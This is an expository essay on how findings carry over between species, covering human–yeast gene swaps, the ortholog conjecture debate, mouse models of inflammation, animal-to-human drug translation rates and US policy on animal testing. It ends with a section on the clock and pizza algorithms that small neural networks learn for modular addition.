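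Lee and Nurse reversed this procedure by finding the gene through what it could do and comparing sequences afterwards. The resemblance between the sequences was separate evidence because they had not used it to pick the gene. They concluded only that elements of the control mechanism were likely to be the same in yeast and humans. Other researchers later found the fruit fly's version by rescuing the same kind of mutant.

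*A new human p34 protein kinase, CDK2* (1991) describes a similar search, in budding yeast with a defective *CDC28*, that found a second human gene, *CDK2*. The proteins made from the two human genes are 65% identical, according to another 1991 abstract, which is reproduced in DrugBank, a database of drugs and their targets. Both genes could replace *CDC28* in budding yeast, but in fission yeast *CDK2* failed under conditions in which the first human gene worked. If the researchers had tried only fission yeast, they might have concluded that *CDK2* could not do this job.

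That team also found that growing human cells switch on *CDK2* slightly before the other gene, and suggested that the two control different stages of the cell cycle. Describing either human gene as controlling both DNA copying and mitosis, as the yeast gene does, may therefore overstate its role.

### Swapping genes by the hundred

In 2015, Science News reported that Aashiq Kachroo and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin had tried the human versions of 414 genes in budding yeast. They chose genes that yeast cannot grow without, so that each swap would give a clear result. Each gene also had exactly one human counterpart, so that no duplicate could compensate for the missing gene. They put the human gene on a small ring of DNA inside the yeast cell. Depending on the strain, they deleted the yeast gene, switched it off with a drug, or used a version that fails when the cells are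 warm.

Human genes replaced 176 of the 414, or 43%. With swaps that other laboratories had already published, the total rose to 200 of 424, or 47%.

Sequence identity predicted whether a swap would work mainly at the extremes. Pairs with more than 50% identity usually succeeded and pairs below 20% usually failed, but most pairs lay in between. A gene's pathway or protein complex was a much better predictor. Human genes replaced 17 of 19 yeast genes in the pathway that makes sterols, the group of fats that includes cholesterol. In three large protein complexes, one that folds other proteins and two that prepare DNA for copying, all 13 swaps failed. A likely reason is that a metabolic enzyme mainly has to recognise a small molecule, which is often the same in both species, while a protein in a complex has to fit neighbours that have evolved along with it.

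The proteasome is a barrel-shaped complex that breaks down unwanted proteins. Human genes could replace 21 of the 28 yeast proteasome genes tested, and the seven failures were grouped within the structure. Human versions of every testable part from one kind of ring in the barrel worked, while five parts from the other kind of ring failed, along with two neighbouring parts of the lid. Genes from a worm and another yeast gave much the same split.

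Laurent and colleagues, from the same group, moved on to yeast genes with several human counterparts. They tested each human gene separately.

| Relationship between the genes | Tested | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One yeast gene, one human gene | 424 yeast genes | 200 (47%) |
| One yeast gene, several human genes | 130 yeast genes | 52 (40%), by at least one human gene |
| The same families, counting each human gene | 308 human genes | 74 (24%) |
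| Several yeast genes, one or more human genes | 29 pairs | 3 (10%) |

The second and third rows differ because usually only some members of a human gene family could replace the yeast gene. Of the 52 yeast genes that a human gene could replace, only 12 could be replaced by every one of their human counterparts. A biologist who knows the yeast gene therefore has to choose which human gene to compare it with. When a yeast gene had two human counterparts, the one that worked tended to have changed less in sequence and to be active in more human tissues.

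The experiments measured only growth, and they covered only genes that yeast needs to survive in the laboratory, about a third of the genes it shares with humans. None of these percentages is therefore a transfer rate for all the shared genes.

### Why a failed swap proves little

A swap could fail because of the method. To check, the group put the missing yeast gene back on a ring of DNA, and 41 of 42 strains recovered. The method rarely fails, so most failed swaps must have another cause.

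Kachroo's team found that the human version of a proteasome part called β2 could not replace the yeast one because it did not fit into the yeast complex. When the researchers changed a single amino acid, a serine at position 214, the human protein worked. It still worked after a second change that should destroy its ability to cut proteins, which is β2's normal function. Yeast can manage without β2's cutting as long as other parts of the proteasome still cut, so a change in that function would not explain the original failure.

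The amount of protein also matters. Seventy-three of the human genes were toxic to yeast at first, and the team could test most of them only after lowering their activity. The result can also depend on the host, as it did with *CDK2*.

A successful swap of a human gene into yeast is evidence that the human and yeast genes share an ability, but it does not by itself prove common ancestry. The human enzyme PMVK, for example, replaced a yeast enzyme that carries out the same reaction in the sterol pathway, even though the two are not homologous. A swap also doesn't show what else the gene does in a human body, and findings that hold in cells can fail in whole animals.

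When a swap does work, researchers can use the yeast to test mutations found in patients. They make thousands of variants of the human gene, grow yeast that depend on them, and see which variants slow growth. *Humanized yeast to model human biology, disease and evolution* lists 386 essential yeast genes that human genes can replace, 157 of them linked to human disease. The test can miss variants that make a protein too active. In one experiment, overactive versions of the enzyme cystathionine beta-synthase looked normal.

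### The dispute over orthologs and paralogs

Separating orthologs from paralogs takes a lot of work. Biologists who want to predict function have usually justified that work by the ortholog conjecture, the claim that orthologs are more alike in function than paralogs. The claim seemed obvious for decades, because one copy of a duplicated gene can change while the other keeps doing the original job.

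Nehrt, Clark and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the Ortholog Conjecture with Comparative Functional Genomic Data from Mammals*, tested it on human and mouse genes and found the opposite. They used GO annotations that came mostly from experiments, for 2,579 pairs of orthologs and 21,771 pairs of paralogs. If $T(p)$ is the set of terms attached to gene $p$, including the broader terms that each one implies, their measure of similarity was

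$$fs(p,q)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|T(p)\cap T(q)|}{|T(p)|}+\frac{|T(p)\cap T(q)|}{|T(q)|}\right).$$

The similarity score is 1 if the two sets of terms are the same and 0 if they have nothing in common. For biological processes, orthologs averaged between 0.4 and 0.5, whether their sequences were 51% or 99% identical. Among pairs with at least 70% identity, paralogs scored significantly higher than orthologs. Data on how active each gene was in 25 tissues also suggested that paralogs were more alike than orthologs.

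Nehrt and colleagues also found that, within families, the closest match to a gene in sequence was also the closest in function 82.9% of the time when that match was a paralog, but 33.4% of the time when it was an ortholog. This contrast is weaker than it looks because only about 21 families in each run had a paralog as the closest sequence, and an ortholog had to be closer in function than every paralog in its family to count as the closest.

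Their explanation was that a gene's function depends mostly on the cell around it, and two genes in the same species share that environment. If so, the best guide to a human gene's function would often be another human gene.

The Gene Ontology's own curators objected that the formula measures how well two lists of terms match, not how well two functions match. Thomas, Wood and colleagues (2012), in *On the Use of Gene Ontology Annotations to Assess Functional Similarity*, re-examined one of Nehrt's examples, the gene *MAP4K2*. The human and mouse proteins are 94% identical but scored only 5%. The human gene had 45 terms and the mouse gene 13, and a single shared term would give that score, since $\frac{1}{2}(1/45+1/13)\approx 0.05$. In the lists that Thomas and colleagues printed, the only shared term was the very general "cellular process". Researchers had studied the human gene's part in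 a chain of signals and the mouse gene's effect on transport inside the cell, but nobody had tested whether the mouse gene also had the signalling role.

Altenhoff and colleagues kept GO annotations but tried to remove the biases. They compared 395,328 pairs of genes from 13 species and made four corrections:

- Authors tend to describe related genes in similar terms, and paralogs from one species were about 40 times as likely as orthologs to have annotations from the same article. Altenhoff and colleagues used only annotations from papers with no author in common. Nehrt and colleagues had checked for shared papers, but not for shared authors.
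- Some terms are common in one species and rare in another, so they calculated how common each term was separately for each species.
- Even random pairs of genes look more alike within a species than between species. They adjusted every score for the similarity of random pairs.
- Labels that curators or programs have copied from a relative naturally match the original, so they kept only experimental ones.

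After these corrections the result reversed. Between the two yeasts, orthologs with a single counterpart in the other species had an average functional similarity of 0.36, against 0.20 for other homologs. The difference was largest for where in the cell a protein works and smallest for molecular function. Across all 13 species, orthologs were still more similar in function than other homologs, but only modestly. Sequence identity again had almost no correlation with functional similarity (about −0.02). Altenhoff and colleagues concluded that the standard view "has validity, but is of only limited practical use."

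Chen and Zhang (2012), in *The Ortholog Conjecture Is Untestable by the Current Gene Ontology*, doubted even this. They calculated Nehrt's measure for the same genes using each year's annotations from 2006 to 2011. For biological processes, similarity rose by 14.8% a year for orthologs, 5.6% for paralogs older than the human–mouse split, and 1.4% for younger paralogs. Orthologs were still less similar in 2011, at 0.40 against 0.55 for the older paralogs and 0.67 for the younger ones, but the gap was changing so fast that it probably reflected the database more than the genes.

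They then read papers that studied a human gene together with its mouse ortholog, choosing pairs whose proteins were identical. Of 31 such pairs, eight had no annotations in common, yet none of the papers on those eight reported a difference in function. Curators had taken some of the supposedly experimental annotations from work on monkeys, rats or hamsters and attached them to the human or mouse gene. Using such annotations to test whether orthologs share functions is circular, and Altenhoff and colleagues' corrections would not have caught them.

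Chen and Zhang therefore turned to gene activity, measured by sequencing the RNA in each tissue. Nehrt's tissue data came from an older method that is unreliable for comparisons between species. In the sequencing data, orthologs generally had more similar activity than paralogs from the same species, which counts against the idea that the surrounding cell matters most, although gene activity doesn't directly measure what a protein does.

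Kryuchkova-Mostacci and Robinson-Rechavi (2016), in *Tissue-Specificity of Gene Expression Diverges Slowly between Orthologs, and Rapidly between Paralogs*, found a clearer difference by measuring how far each gene's activity is confined to particular tissues. For orthologs, this measure had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.89 between humans and other four-limbed vertebrates, and still 0.43 between humans and flies. Paralogs within humans were much less alike, including recent duplicates. The researchers thought the evidence overall leaned towards the conjecture, but wrote that functional data had "failed so far to strongly support or invalidate it."

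The case for relying on orthologs is therefore good when predicting where a gene is active, but weak when predicting what its protein does. Orthology is still worth establishing, but ignoring a well-studied human paralog would be a mistake. PAN-GO combines evidence from orthologs and paralogs, and uses the gene tree to infer which functions a gene is likely to have kept.

### How much of the human record comes from relatives

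The PAN-GO set that Feuermann and colleagues published in 2025 contains 68,667 annotations for 17,079 human genes, or 82% of those that encode proteins. Experiments on the human gene itself support 38% of the annotations, and the other 62% are inferred from related genes. About half of the inferred annotations, 21,098, rest only on experiments in other species. Mouse experiments support around 60% of the whole set, and experiments on the bacterium *E. coli* support about 3%.

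These shares depend on what the curators kept in the edited summary. They left out most of the direct annotations for human genes, often because several described the same function. Counting genes instead of annotations makes the contribution of relatives look smaller. According to Aleksander and colleagues, experimental evidence alone covered 68% of human genes, compared with 82% for PAN-GO. A second version of PAN-GO has since raised its coverage to 84%.

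Most experimental annotations are for genes in species other than humans. Of the 713,330 that Feuermann and colleagues started from, 147,872 (about 21%) were for human genes. Experimental annotations are also a small part of GO as a whole, which covers many species that hardly any laboratories study. In 2012, Altenhoff and colleagues put them at less than 1% of all annotations.

The inferred labels have an estimated reliability of 90–97%, whereas human genes could replace fewer than half of the yeast genes tested, because replacement is a stricter test. The label for β2 identifies it as part of the proteasome, which is true in both species, but doesn't show whether human β2 fits into the yeast proteasome. A transfer rate for genes is therefore clear only if it specifies how much of the original finding was supposed to carry over.

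Many human genes are also only partly described. In the second version of PAN-GO, 47% have at least one label for each of molecular function, place in the cell and biological process. Coverage is lower for organisms whose relatives biologists have studied less. On average, PAN-GO has a label for 78% of the genes in a vertebrate, 43% in a plant and 35% in an archaeon, a single-celled organism that resembles a bacterium.

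## Where findings from other species fail in humans

Almost 99% of mouse genes have an equivalent in humans, according to Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016) in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment*, but mice have been a poor guide to treating some human diseases. Researchers rely heavily on mice to find and test drugs meant to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients. Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, counted nearly 150 clinical trials of such drugs, all of which had failed.

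What a gene does for an animal depends partly on when cells switch it on, which other genes or cells it works with, and the body and environment around them. A finding about a circuit or a disease relies on several of these conditions, and evolution can change any of them without changing the gene. If four such conditions each had an independent 80% chance of being the same in humans, there would be a 41% chance that all four were the same.

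### The same genes under different control

Researchers on Mouse ENCODE, a project to catalogue the working parts of the mouse genome, analysed 100 mouse cell types and tissues. Much of the gene activity matched that in humans, but in some pathways it differed considerably. UC San Diego's *Of Mice, Not Men* reports that the researchers had expected similar genes to be active in similar ways in both species.

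Some of the change is in promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. *The frequent evolutionary birth and death of functional promoters* compares 52 matched human and mouse tissues and finds that more than 56% of protein-coding genes have gained or lost a promoter since the two species diverged. Many genes have several promoters, so losing one doesn't necessarily silence the gene, but it may change which tissues use it.

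Differences in how laboratories process samples can look like differences between species. Members of the Mouse ENCODE consortium reported that gene activity in a mouse heart was more like that in a mouse brain or liver than that in a human heart. Yoav Gilad of the University of Chicago disputed this. Madhusoodanan's *Batch Effect Behind Species-Specific Results?* describes a reanalysis suggesting that gene activity groups by tissue rather than by species. A batch effect is a difference that comes from processing samples at separate times or on separate machines. If a laboratory processes most of its mouse samples in one batch and most of its human samples in another, the species can look more different than they are.

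Two species may produce the same result but control it differently, because the genes and connections behind an outcome can change over evolutionary time while the outcome stays the same. True and Haag named this developmental system drift in 2001. *Evolution of alternative transcriptional circuits with identical logic* (Tsong, Tuch and colleagues, 2006) describes a clear case in yeasts.

Budding yeast has two mating types, **a** and α. An **a** cell has to switch on a small group of genes to mate, and an α cell has to keep them off. *Candida albicans*, a distantly related yeast that lives in people, produces the same pattern by a different mechanism.

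| | In **a** cells | In α cells |
|---|---|---|
| *Candida albicans* | The protein **a**2 switches the genes on | There is no **a**2, so the genes stay off |
| Budding yeast | The genes are on by default | The protein α2 switches the genes off |

*Candida* also has an α2 protein but does not use it to keep these genes off in α cells. A biologist who had studied only budding yeast would wrongly expect removing α2 from those cells to switch the genes on. Tsong and colleagues concluded that the common ancestor used the activator, as *Candida* still does. The budding yeast line then acquired the repressor, and for a time probably had both. During that time, cells could lose the activator and still regulate the genes correctly, so natural selection did not prevent the loss.

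The yeast case helps explain how a finding from one species can be right about what a system does in another but wrong about how it does it. A biologist could safely assume that the same types of cell use these genes in both species, but a drug designed to block α2 would affect the genes in only one of them.

### Circuits that differ inside and behave alike

Nerve circuits can differ in this way even between members of one species. Crabs and lobsters have a small circuit that drives a three-part rhythm in the stomach muscles. Prinz, Bucher and Marder built a three-cell computer model of it in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). They varied the cells' electrical properties and the strengths of their connections, ran all of the roughly 20 million combinations, and compared the resulting rhythms with recordings from real lobsters.

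About 450,000 versions, or 2% of the total, produced a rhythm within the range seen in the living animals on all 15 measures. Some of these versions had very different connection strengths and cell properties, yet their rhythms were almost indistinguishable.

This was a simulation, and real animals may use only some of the settings that would work. It still shows that measuring one connection in one animal may reveal little about the same connection in the next. Averaging across animals may not help either, since Golowasch and colleagues found in 2002 that a model neuron built from the average properties of several working ones can fail to behave like any of them. Two circuits with the same rhythm may also react differently to a drug, because the drug acts on their parts, which can differ.

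Hodge and colleagues compared human and mouse brain cells in *Conserved cell types with divergent features in human versus mouse cortex* (2019). They measured which genes were active in nearly 16,000 individual cell nuclei from the middle temporal gyrus, a region on the side of the human cortex, and sorted the cells into 75 types. The overall set of types matched the mouse set surprisingly well, and the researchers could use mouse cells to predict properties of the corresponding human types, such as where their fibres lead.

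The paired human and mouse cell types still differed in abundance, shape, the cortical layers they occupied and the genes they used. Serotonin receptor genes were among those whose activity differed most. Many psychiatric drugs act on the serotonin system, so a drug might reach the matching cell type in a mouse but have a different effect there than in a human. Some of the differences may come from comparing different brain regions, because the mouse cells were from visual and motor areas.

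Retinas show a similar pattern across more species. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* describes a comparison of 17 species in which evolution mostly changed the proportions of cell types and seldom added or removed a type. The cells that detect light differed less between species than the cells that send processed signals to the brain.

A list of cell types is not enough to work out what the circuits compute, so researchers recorded from the motor cortex of mice, monkeys and humans during movements such as reaching. At any moment, the activity of the recorded cells is a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and over time the point traces a path. The dynamics, which are the rules by which one pattern of activity leads to the next, were highly conserved across the three species. The differences in behaviour appeared in the shapes of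 the paths. The dynamics of movement differed less between species than the dynamics of different brain regions did within the same person.

Motor cortex is homologous in all three species, so inheritance could explain the match. The researchers also trained artificial networks to make reaching movements and altered them, and the results supported the view that constraints on the circuits keep the dynamics similar. But the finding covers only one region and a few basic movements, and other circuits differ even between close relatives.

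The Transmitter describes two species of deer mouse that respond differently to threats. One lives among dense vegetation and runs, and a region deep in its brain, the dorsal periaqueductal gray, controls the escape. The other lives on open sand dunes, where running would expose it, and tends to freeze. In that species the same region does not control escape. To predict whether a circuit has kept its role, a biologist therefore has to consider whether two species still face the same problem, as well as how closely they are related.

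### The dispute over inflamed mice

Whole-body responses to injury involve many circuits and cell types. Seok and colleagues tested how well mice reproduce the human responses by measuring gene activity in white blood cells. The human samples came from 167 patients with severe injuries, 244 with burns, and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of endotoxin, a bacterial poison. Each condition had a mouse model, with 16 treated mice and 16 controls.

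Their analysis had three main steps:

1. They picked the genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in one or more of the human conditions, with a strict test to exclude chance results. Of these, 4,918 had a mouse ortholog that they could measure.
2. For each gene and condition, they found the largest change at any time after the injury.
3. They compared these changes between conditions, using the squared correlation $R^2$ and the share of genes that changed in the same direction.

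Changes in gene activity after human injuries closely matched those after human burns, with an $R^2$ of 0.91 and 97% of genes changing in the same direction. Between any human condition and any mouse model, $R^2$ was at most 0.09, and 47–63% of genes changed in the same direction, where chance would give 50%. The mouse models hardly matched each other either. Gene activity returned to normal within four days in the mice, but took one to six months or more in patients.

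Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and came to the opposite conclusion. They compared only genes that had changed significantly in both species. The share of genes changing in the same direction rose to 77–93%, and Spearman's correlation, which uses the rank order of the changes instead of their sizes, was between 0.43 and 0.68. They blamed the earlier result on "inappropriately biased methodologies" (quoted in *Pick one*, a 2014 commentary on the dispute).

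Both groups also calculated the ordinary Pearson correlation $R$, and Medical Xpress' *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (2014), which carries a press release from Miyakawa's university, gives the two sets of figures. They compare human burns with mouse models of burns, injury, sepsis and infection. Squaring them puts everything on the scale of the 2013 paper:

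| Genes compared | $R$ | $R^2$ | Changed in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in patients, whatever happened in mice | 0.14–0.28 | 0.02–0.08 | 55–61% |
| Changed in both patients and mice | 0.36–0.59 | 0.13–0.35 | 77–93% |
| Human injuries against human burns | 0.95 | 0.91 | 97% |

The two papers contrast partly because one reports $R^2$ and the other reports unsquared correlations. Takao and Miyakawa also emphasised p-values as small as about $10^{-35}$. A p-value that small rules out chance, but with hundreds or thousands of genes even a moderate correlation can produce one. On the same scale, the mice match the patients clearly better under the second choice of genes, but still far less closely than two groups of patients match each other.

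The rest of the contrast comes from the choice of genes. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. In mice, 300 of their orthologs also respond, 90% of them in the same direction as in patients. The other 700 fluctuate at random, so half of them match the human direction by chance. Counting all 1,000 genes gives 620 in agreement, or 62%, while counting only the 300 gives 90%. Both calculations are correct, and these invented numbers are close to the published ones.

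Seok and colleagues' choice of genes measures how much of the human response appears in mice, while Takao and Miyakawa's measures whether genes that respond in both species tend to respond in the same way. A drug developer who has only mouse data cannot use the second choice, because it requires knowing which genes respond in humans. The developer needs to know how often a gene that responds in mice also responds in people. Seok and colleagues partly checked this by starting from the genes that responded in mice, and the mouse correlations rose only slightly, to an $R^2$ of at most 0.22.

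To avoid choosing genes by a cut-off, Weidner and colleagues used gene set enrichment analysis, which assigns all measured genes to known pathways and tests whether each pathway as a whole is more or less active. They then measured how well the inflammatory pathways affected in one study predicted those affected in another. The average predictive value was 61% between two human studies, 48% between a human and a mouse study, and 44% between two mouse studies. Overlap was significantly better than chance in 57% of the human–mouse comparisons.

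Mouse models varied widely around these averages. Models in which researchers injected *Staphylococcus aureus*, or punctured the gut so that its contents leaked out, reached 62% on average, as good as one human study's prediction of another. Mice given endotoxin by mouth, or *Streptococcus pneumoniae* through the windpipe, showed no correlation with patients. Weidner and colleagues chose the best group after seeing the results, so a new study of the same kind would probably score below 62%.

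They also applied Takao and Miyakawa's method to more of the data, and 121 of 137 comparisons came out significant. A test that nearly every comparison passes cannot help a researcher choose a mouse model. This seems a more serious weakness than any statistical error, because some models are evidently much better than others.

The original comparison was unfair to the mouse models in other ways. The mice were all young males of one inbred strain, whereas the patients varied in age, sex and medical history. Half of the burn patients had burns over more than 53% of their skin. The mice had burns over 25%, and would not reliably survive much larger ones without intensive care. Patients also received fluids, surgery and many drugs, which may have made the two patient groups look more alike than their injuries alone would have. Treatment cannot fully explain the similarity among humans, though,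 because the healthy volunteers given endotoxin also resembled the injured patients moderately well, with an $R^2$ of 0.47.

Mice also tolerate infection far better than people. Seok and colleagues give the lethal dose of endotoxin for most mouse strains as 5–25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 30 nanograms per kilogram has reportedly sent a human into shock. The mouse dose is about 170,000 to 830,000 times larger. Each species' immune system evolved under pressure from the microbes it met, so a difference between species is less surprising in the immune system than in, say, the proteasome.

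### What becomes of treatments tested in animals

Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed treatments over many diseases. They collected 122 systematic reviews that covered 367 treatments, found the first animal study of each, and looked for later human studies. For the 281 treatments whose first animal study was more than ten years old, these are the shares that reached each stage:

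| Field | Treatments | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory diseases, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

Circulatory diseases make up well over half of the list and have hardly any approvals. Leaving them out would raise the approval rate to roughly 10%, so the 5% figure depends a good deal on how many treatments for stroke and cardiac arrest the reviews included. People may also be more likely to review translation in fields where some treatments have already reached patients, which would make the figures too high.

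Ineichen and colleagues also reported 86% "concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. This figure is a pooled ratio, not the percentage of treatments that worked in animals and then worked in humans. For each of 62 treatments, they compared the share of clinical studies with a positive result with the share of animal studies with a positive result, then pooled the ratios. Overall, 79% of animal studies, 62% of clinical studies and 50% of randomised trials were positive.

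Such a ratio can be close to 1 even when animal and clinical studies disagree about which treatments work. If treatment A has positive results in 80% of its animal studies and 40% of its clinical studies, and treatment B has the reverse, their ratios are 0.5 and 2. Pooled with equal weights on a logarithmic scale, as is usual for ratios, they give exactly 1, or "100% concordance", even though the animal studies favoured the wrong treatment. In the review's data, treatments for neurological diseases had a ratio of 0.99, yet the review mentions Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury as fields where promising animal results have led to little practical use.

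A newer review looked at a narrower field. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, examined 1,257 studies of acute injuries in rats, mice and other small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. About 20% of the studies led on to human trials. From these, the team identified 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify:

- 3 were new drugs that regulators approved for the use tested in animals, and 4 more had approval for that use with some qualification, such as belonging to a class of drugs already in use
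- 29 had approval only for a different use
- 15 had definitely failed in trials
- 27 had no approval, and 5 had it only in certain countries.

Entwistle and colleagues call 3 out of 83, or 3.6%, the true success rate for new treatments in this field. But their 83 drugs came from studies that had already led to human trials, so the success rate for everything tested in animals would be lower. Counting only the drugs in the same table with a clear outcome for the tested use gives 7 approvals and 15 failures, a success rate of 32%. That figure is too high, since some of the 29 drugs approved for other uses had probably failed in the tested use.

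### Why an approval rate is not a transfer rate

For a treatment that works in animals, the transfer rate would be the chance that it also works in people. Approval requires more than that:

$$P(\text{approved}) = P(\text{tested in people}) \times P(\text{works}\mid\text{tested}) \times P(\text{approved}\mid\text{works})$$

The approval rate is the product of the share of treatments that developers test in people, the share of those that work, and the share of working treatments that regulators approve. Only the second is close to a transfer rate. If developers test half of all treatments, half of those work, and regulators approve a fifth of the ones that work, the approval rate is 5%. It is also 5% if developers test half, only a tenth of those work, and regulators approve all the ones that work. Developers may also drop a treatment before testing it in people because it would not make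 money or because a competitor has a better one, which is not evidence that it would have failed.

The success rate of treatments that looked promising in animals can depend heavily on whether untested treatments are counted. *Animal to human translation*, a review of earlier attempts to measure agreement, describes an older tally of 101 articles that announced promising treatments based on animal data. Only 16 of the treatments went into clinical trials, and 12 of those had a positive result. That is 12% of all the articles but 75% of the treatments tested. Developers presumably tested the most promising ones, so 75% is too high an estimate for the rest. In another study the review describes, results in animals and people agreed for three of six treatments.

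The middle term measures transfer only roughly, because some animal results were wrong even for the animals, which left no real finding to transfer. Entwistle and colleagues found that 18% of the studies they examined used an adequate method of assigning animals to groups at random. In 34%, they found clear evidence that the people judging the outcome did not know which animals had received the treatment. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that weak design in both animal studies and small early trials explains much of the drop between early promise and approval.

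Other failures come from testing a treatment under one set of conditions and using it under another. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs about 9.5 minutes after their hearts stopped, while people received them after about 19.4 minutes. Stroke researchers often used young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, worked in both animals and people, but a severe side effect did not appear in the animal studies because it involves a virus that rodents do not carry.

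Approval also doesn't prove that an animal result carried over to humans. For 49 of the treatments that reached a clinical study (31% of the total), the first published animal experiment came after the first human one, so it could not have guided the decision to try the treatment in people.

People often ignore these distinctions when they quote the numbers. *FDA Modernization Act 3.0*, a campaign page, cites a statement by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that more than nine in ten drugs with good safety and efficacy results in animals never gain approval. It concludes that animal tests are wrong nine times out of ten. But working out how often the tests are wrong also requires knowing how the drugs they reject would affect people, and developers seldom give people those drugs. A test could correctly stop many poisonous drugs even if only a tenth of the drugs it lets through succeed.

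### US policy on animal tests

According to Medical Xpress, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, responded to the 2013 mouse paper with plans for "tissue chips", small devices containing human cells. US policy moved further in that direction in December 2022, when a law ended a federal requirement, in force since 1938, that developers test new drugs on animals before giving them to people (Species Unite, *Ask Your Senators to Support the FDA Modernization Act 3.0*).

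In April 2025 the FDA published a roadmap for reducing animal tests of drug safety, and the NIH announced that it would put more emphasis on research methods based on human biology. In July 2025 the NIH added that it would no longer issue calls for proposals restricted to animal models. RAPS's *Experts say FDA’s plan to reduce animal testing is already seeing success* reports that a group of experts judged after a year that the roadmap was already having an effect, but expected difficulties in using the new methods on a larger scale and in getting other countries' regulators to accept them.

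The FDA's regulations still referred to animal tests until September 2026, when a new rule replaced the phrase with "nonclinical tests". The FDA (2026) states that the rule neither bans animal studies nor changes how much evidence a developer must provide. The agency also opened a database with 25 examples of alternatives to animal studies in use. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that would require the agency to carry out the 2022 law in full, and the House passed a different version in July 2026. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the bill can become law.

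The poor record of animal studies does not by itself show that the alternatives will do better. Ineichen and colleagues suggest comparing it with the record of medical devices, which companies develop largely without animals, and think the success rates might be just as modest. Human cells on a chip remove the differences between species, including those in how cells control their genes. But they also leave out most of the body, so researchers still have to find out whether a result in a few thousand liver cells will hold in a patient who has an immune system and other illnesses and takes other medicines.

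## Small networks whose algorithm has been worked out in full

Researchers can come close to listing everything that happens in two small neural networks trained on arithmetic and comparing the lists, which biologists cannot do for a mouse and a patient. The task has an exact mathematical description, and a computer can run every possible input. Addition modulo 59, for instance, has only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. Once researchers know how one network gets its answers, they can check whether a second network uses the same method, instead of guessing from two neurons being active on the same inputs.

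Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether such networks are alike.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In modular addition, numbers wrap around, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. The network receives two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and gives each possible answer $c$ a score, or logit. Its answer is the $c$ with the highest score.

During training, networks often come to place the numbers around a circle. If there are $p$ numbers, then $a$ sits at

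$$E_a=(\cos wa,\ \sin wa),\qquad w=2\pi k/p.$$

The whole number $k$ is the frequency. With $p=12$ and $k=1$, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face, with a step of 30° from each number to the next. With $k=5$, each step is 150°, so the numbers appear around the circle in a different order.

Neel Nanda and colleagues had found a transformer that solved the task by adding angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the clock algorithm. For 10 + 3, the angles are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or one o'clock. The network only has coordinates, so to add angles it has to multiply:

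$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb$$

A similar formula gives the sine. The logit for each answer is then

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos w(a+b-c),$$

which is highest when $c=a+b$.

Attention can do the multiplying, because it scales the information it copies by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer with this ability removed, by fixing its attention to be uniform. It still learned to add, using what they call the pizza algorithm. It averages the two positions:

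$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies at 15°, about 0.26 of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 7 and 6, which also add up to 1, lies at 195°, about 0.97 of the way out. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it falls in.

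Doubling the angle gives the answer, since 15° and 195° both double to the direction of one o'clock. The network can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Two neurons are enough to compute an absolute value if they use ReLU, the rule that replaces negative totals with zero. The resulting logit is

$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c).$$

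The extra factor makes the scores smaller when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle, and zero when they are opposite. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre of the circle, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. Networks partly make up for this by using several frequencies at once, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, compared with 100% for a clock network with three.

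The two algorithms can be told apart by whether the correct answer's logit depends on $a-b$. In the network with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75%. Among transformers trained with attention set between uniform and ordinary, those closer to uniform used the pizza algorithm and those closer to ordinary used the clock. In wider networks, the change to the clock came at a setting closer to ordinary attention.

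So changing one design setting seemed to produce a different algorithm, even though the networks compared all solved the same task perfectly. These were also the tidier networks, the ones that arranged their numbers in circles. By the study's strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers did this, and 6–12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

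### An algorithm made of matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for a common algorithm across a family of tasks, each based on a mathematical group. A group is a set of operations that can be performed one after another and can each be undone. Addition modulo $p$ is a group, and so are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, known as $S_5$. Given two operations $a$ and $b$, the network has to identify $ab$, the single operation equivalent to doing $b$ and then $a$.

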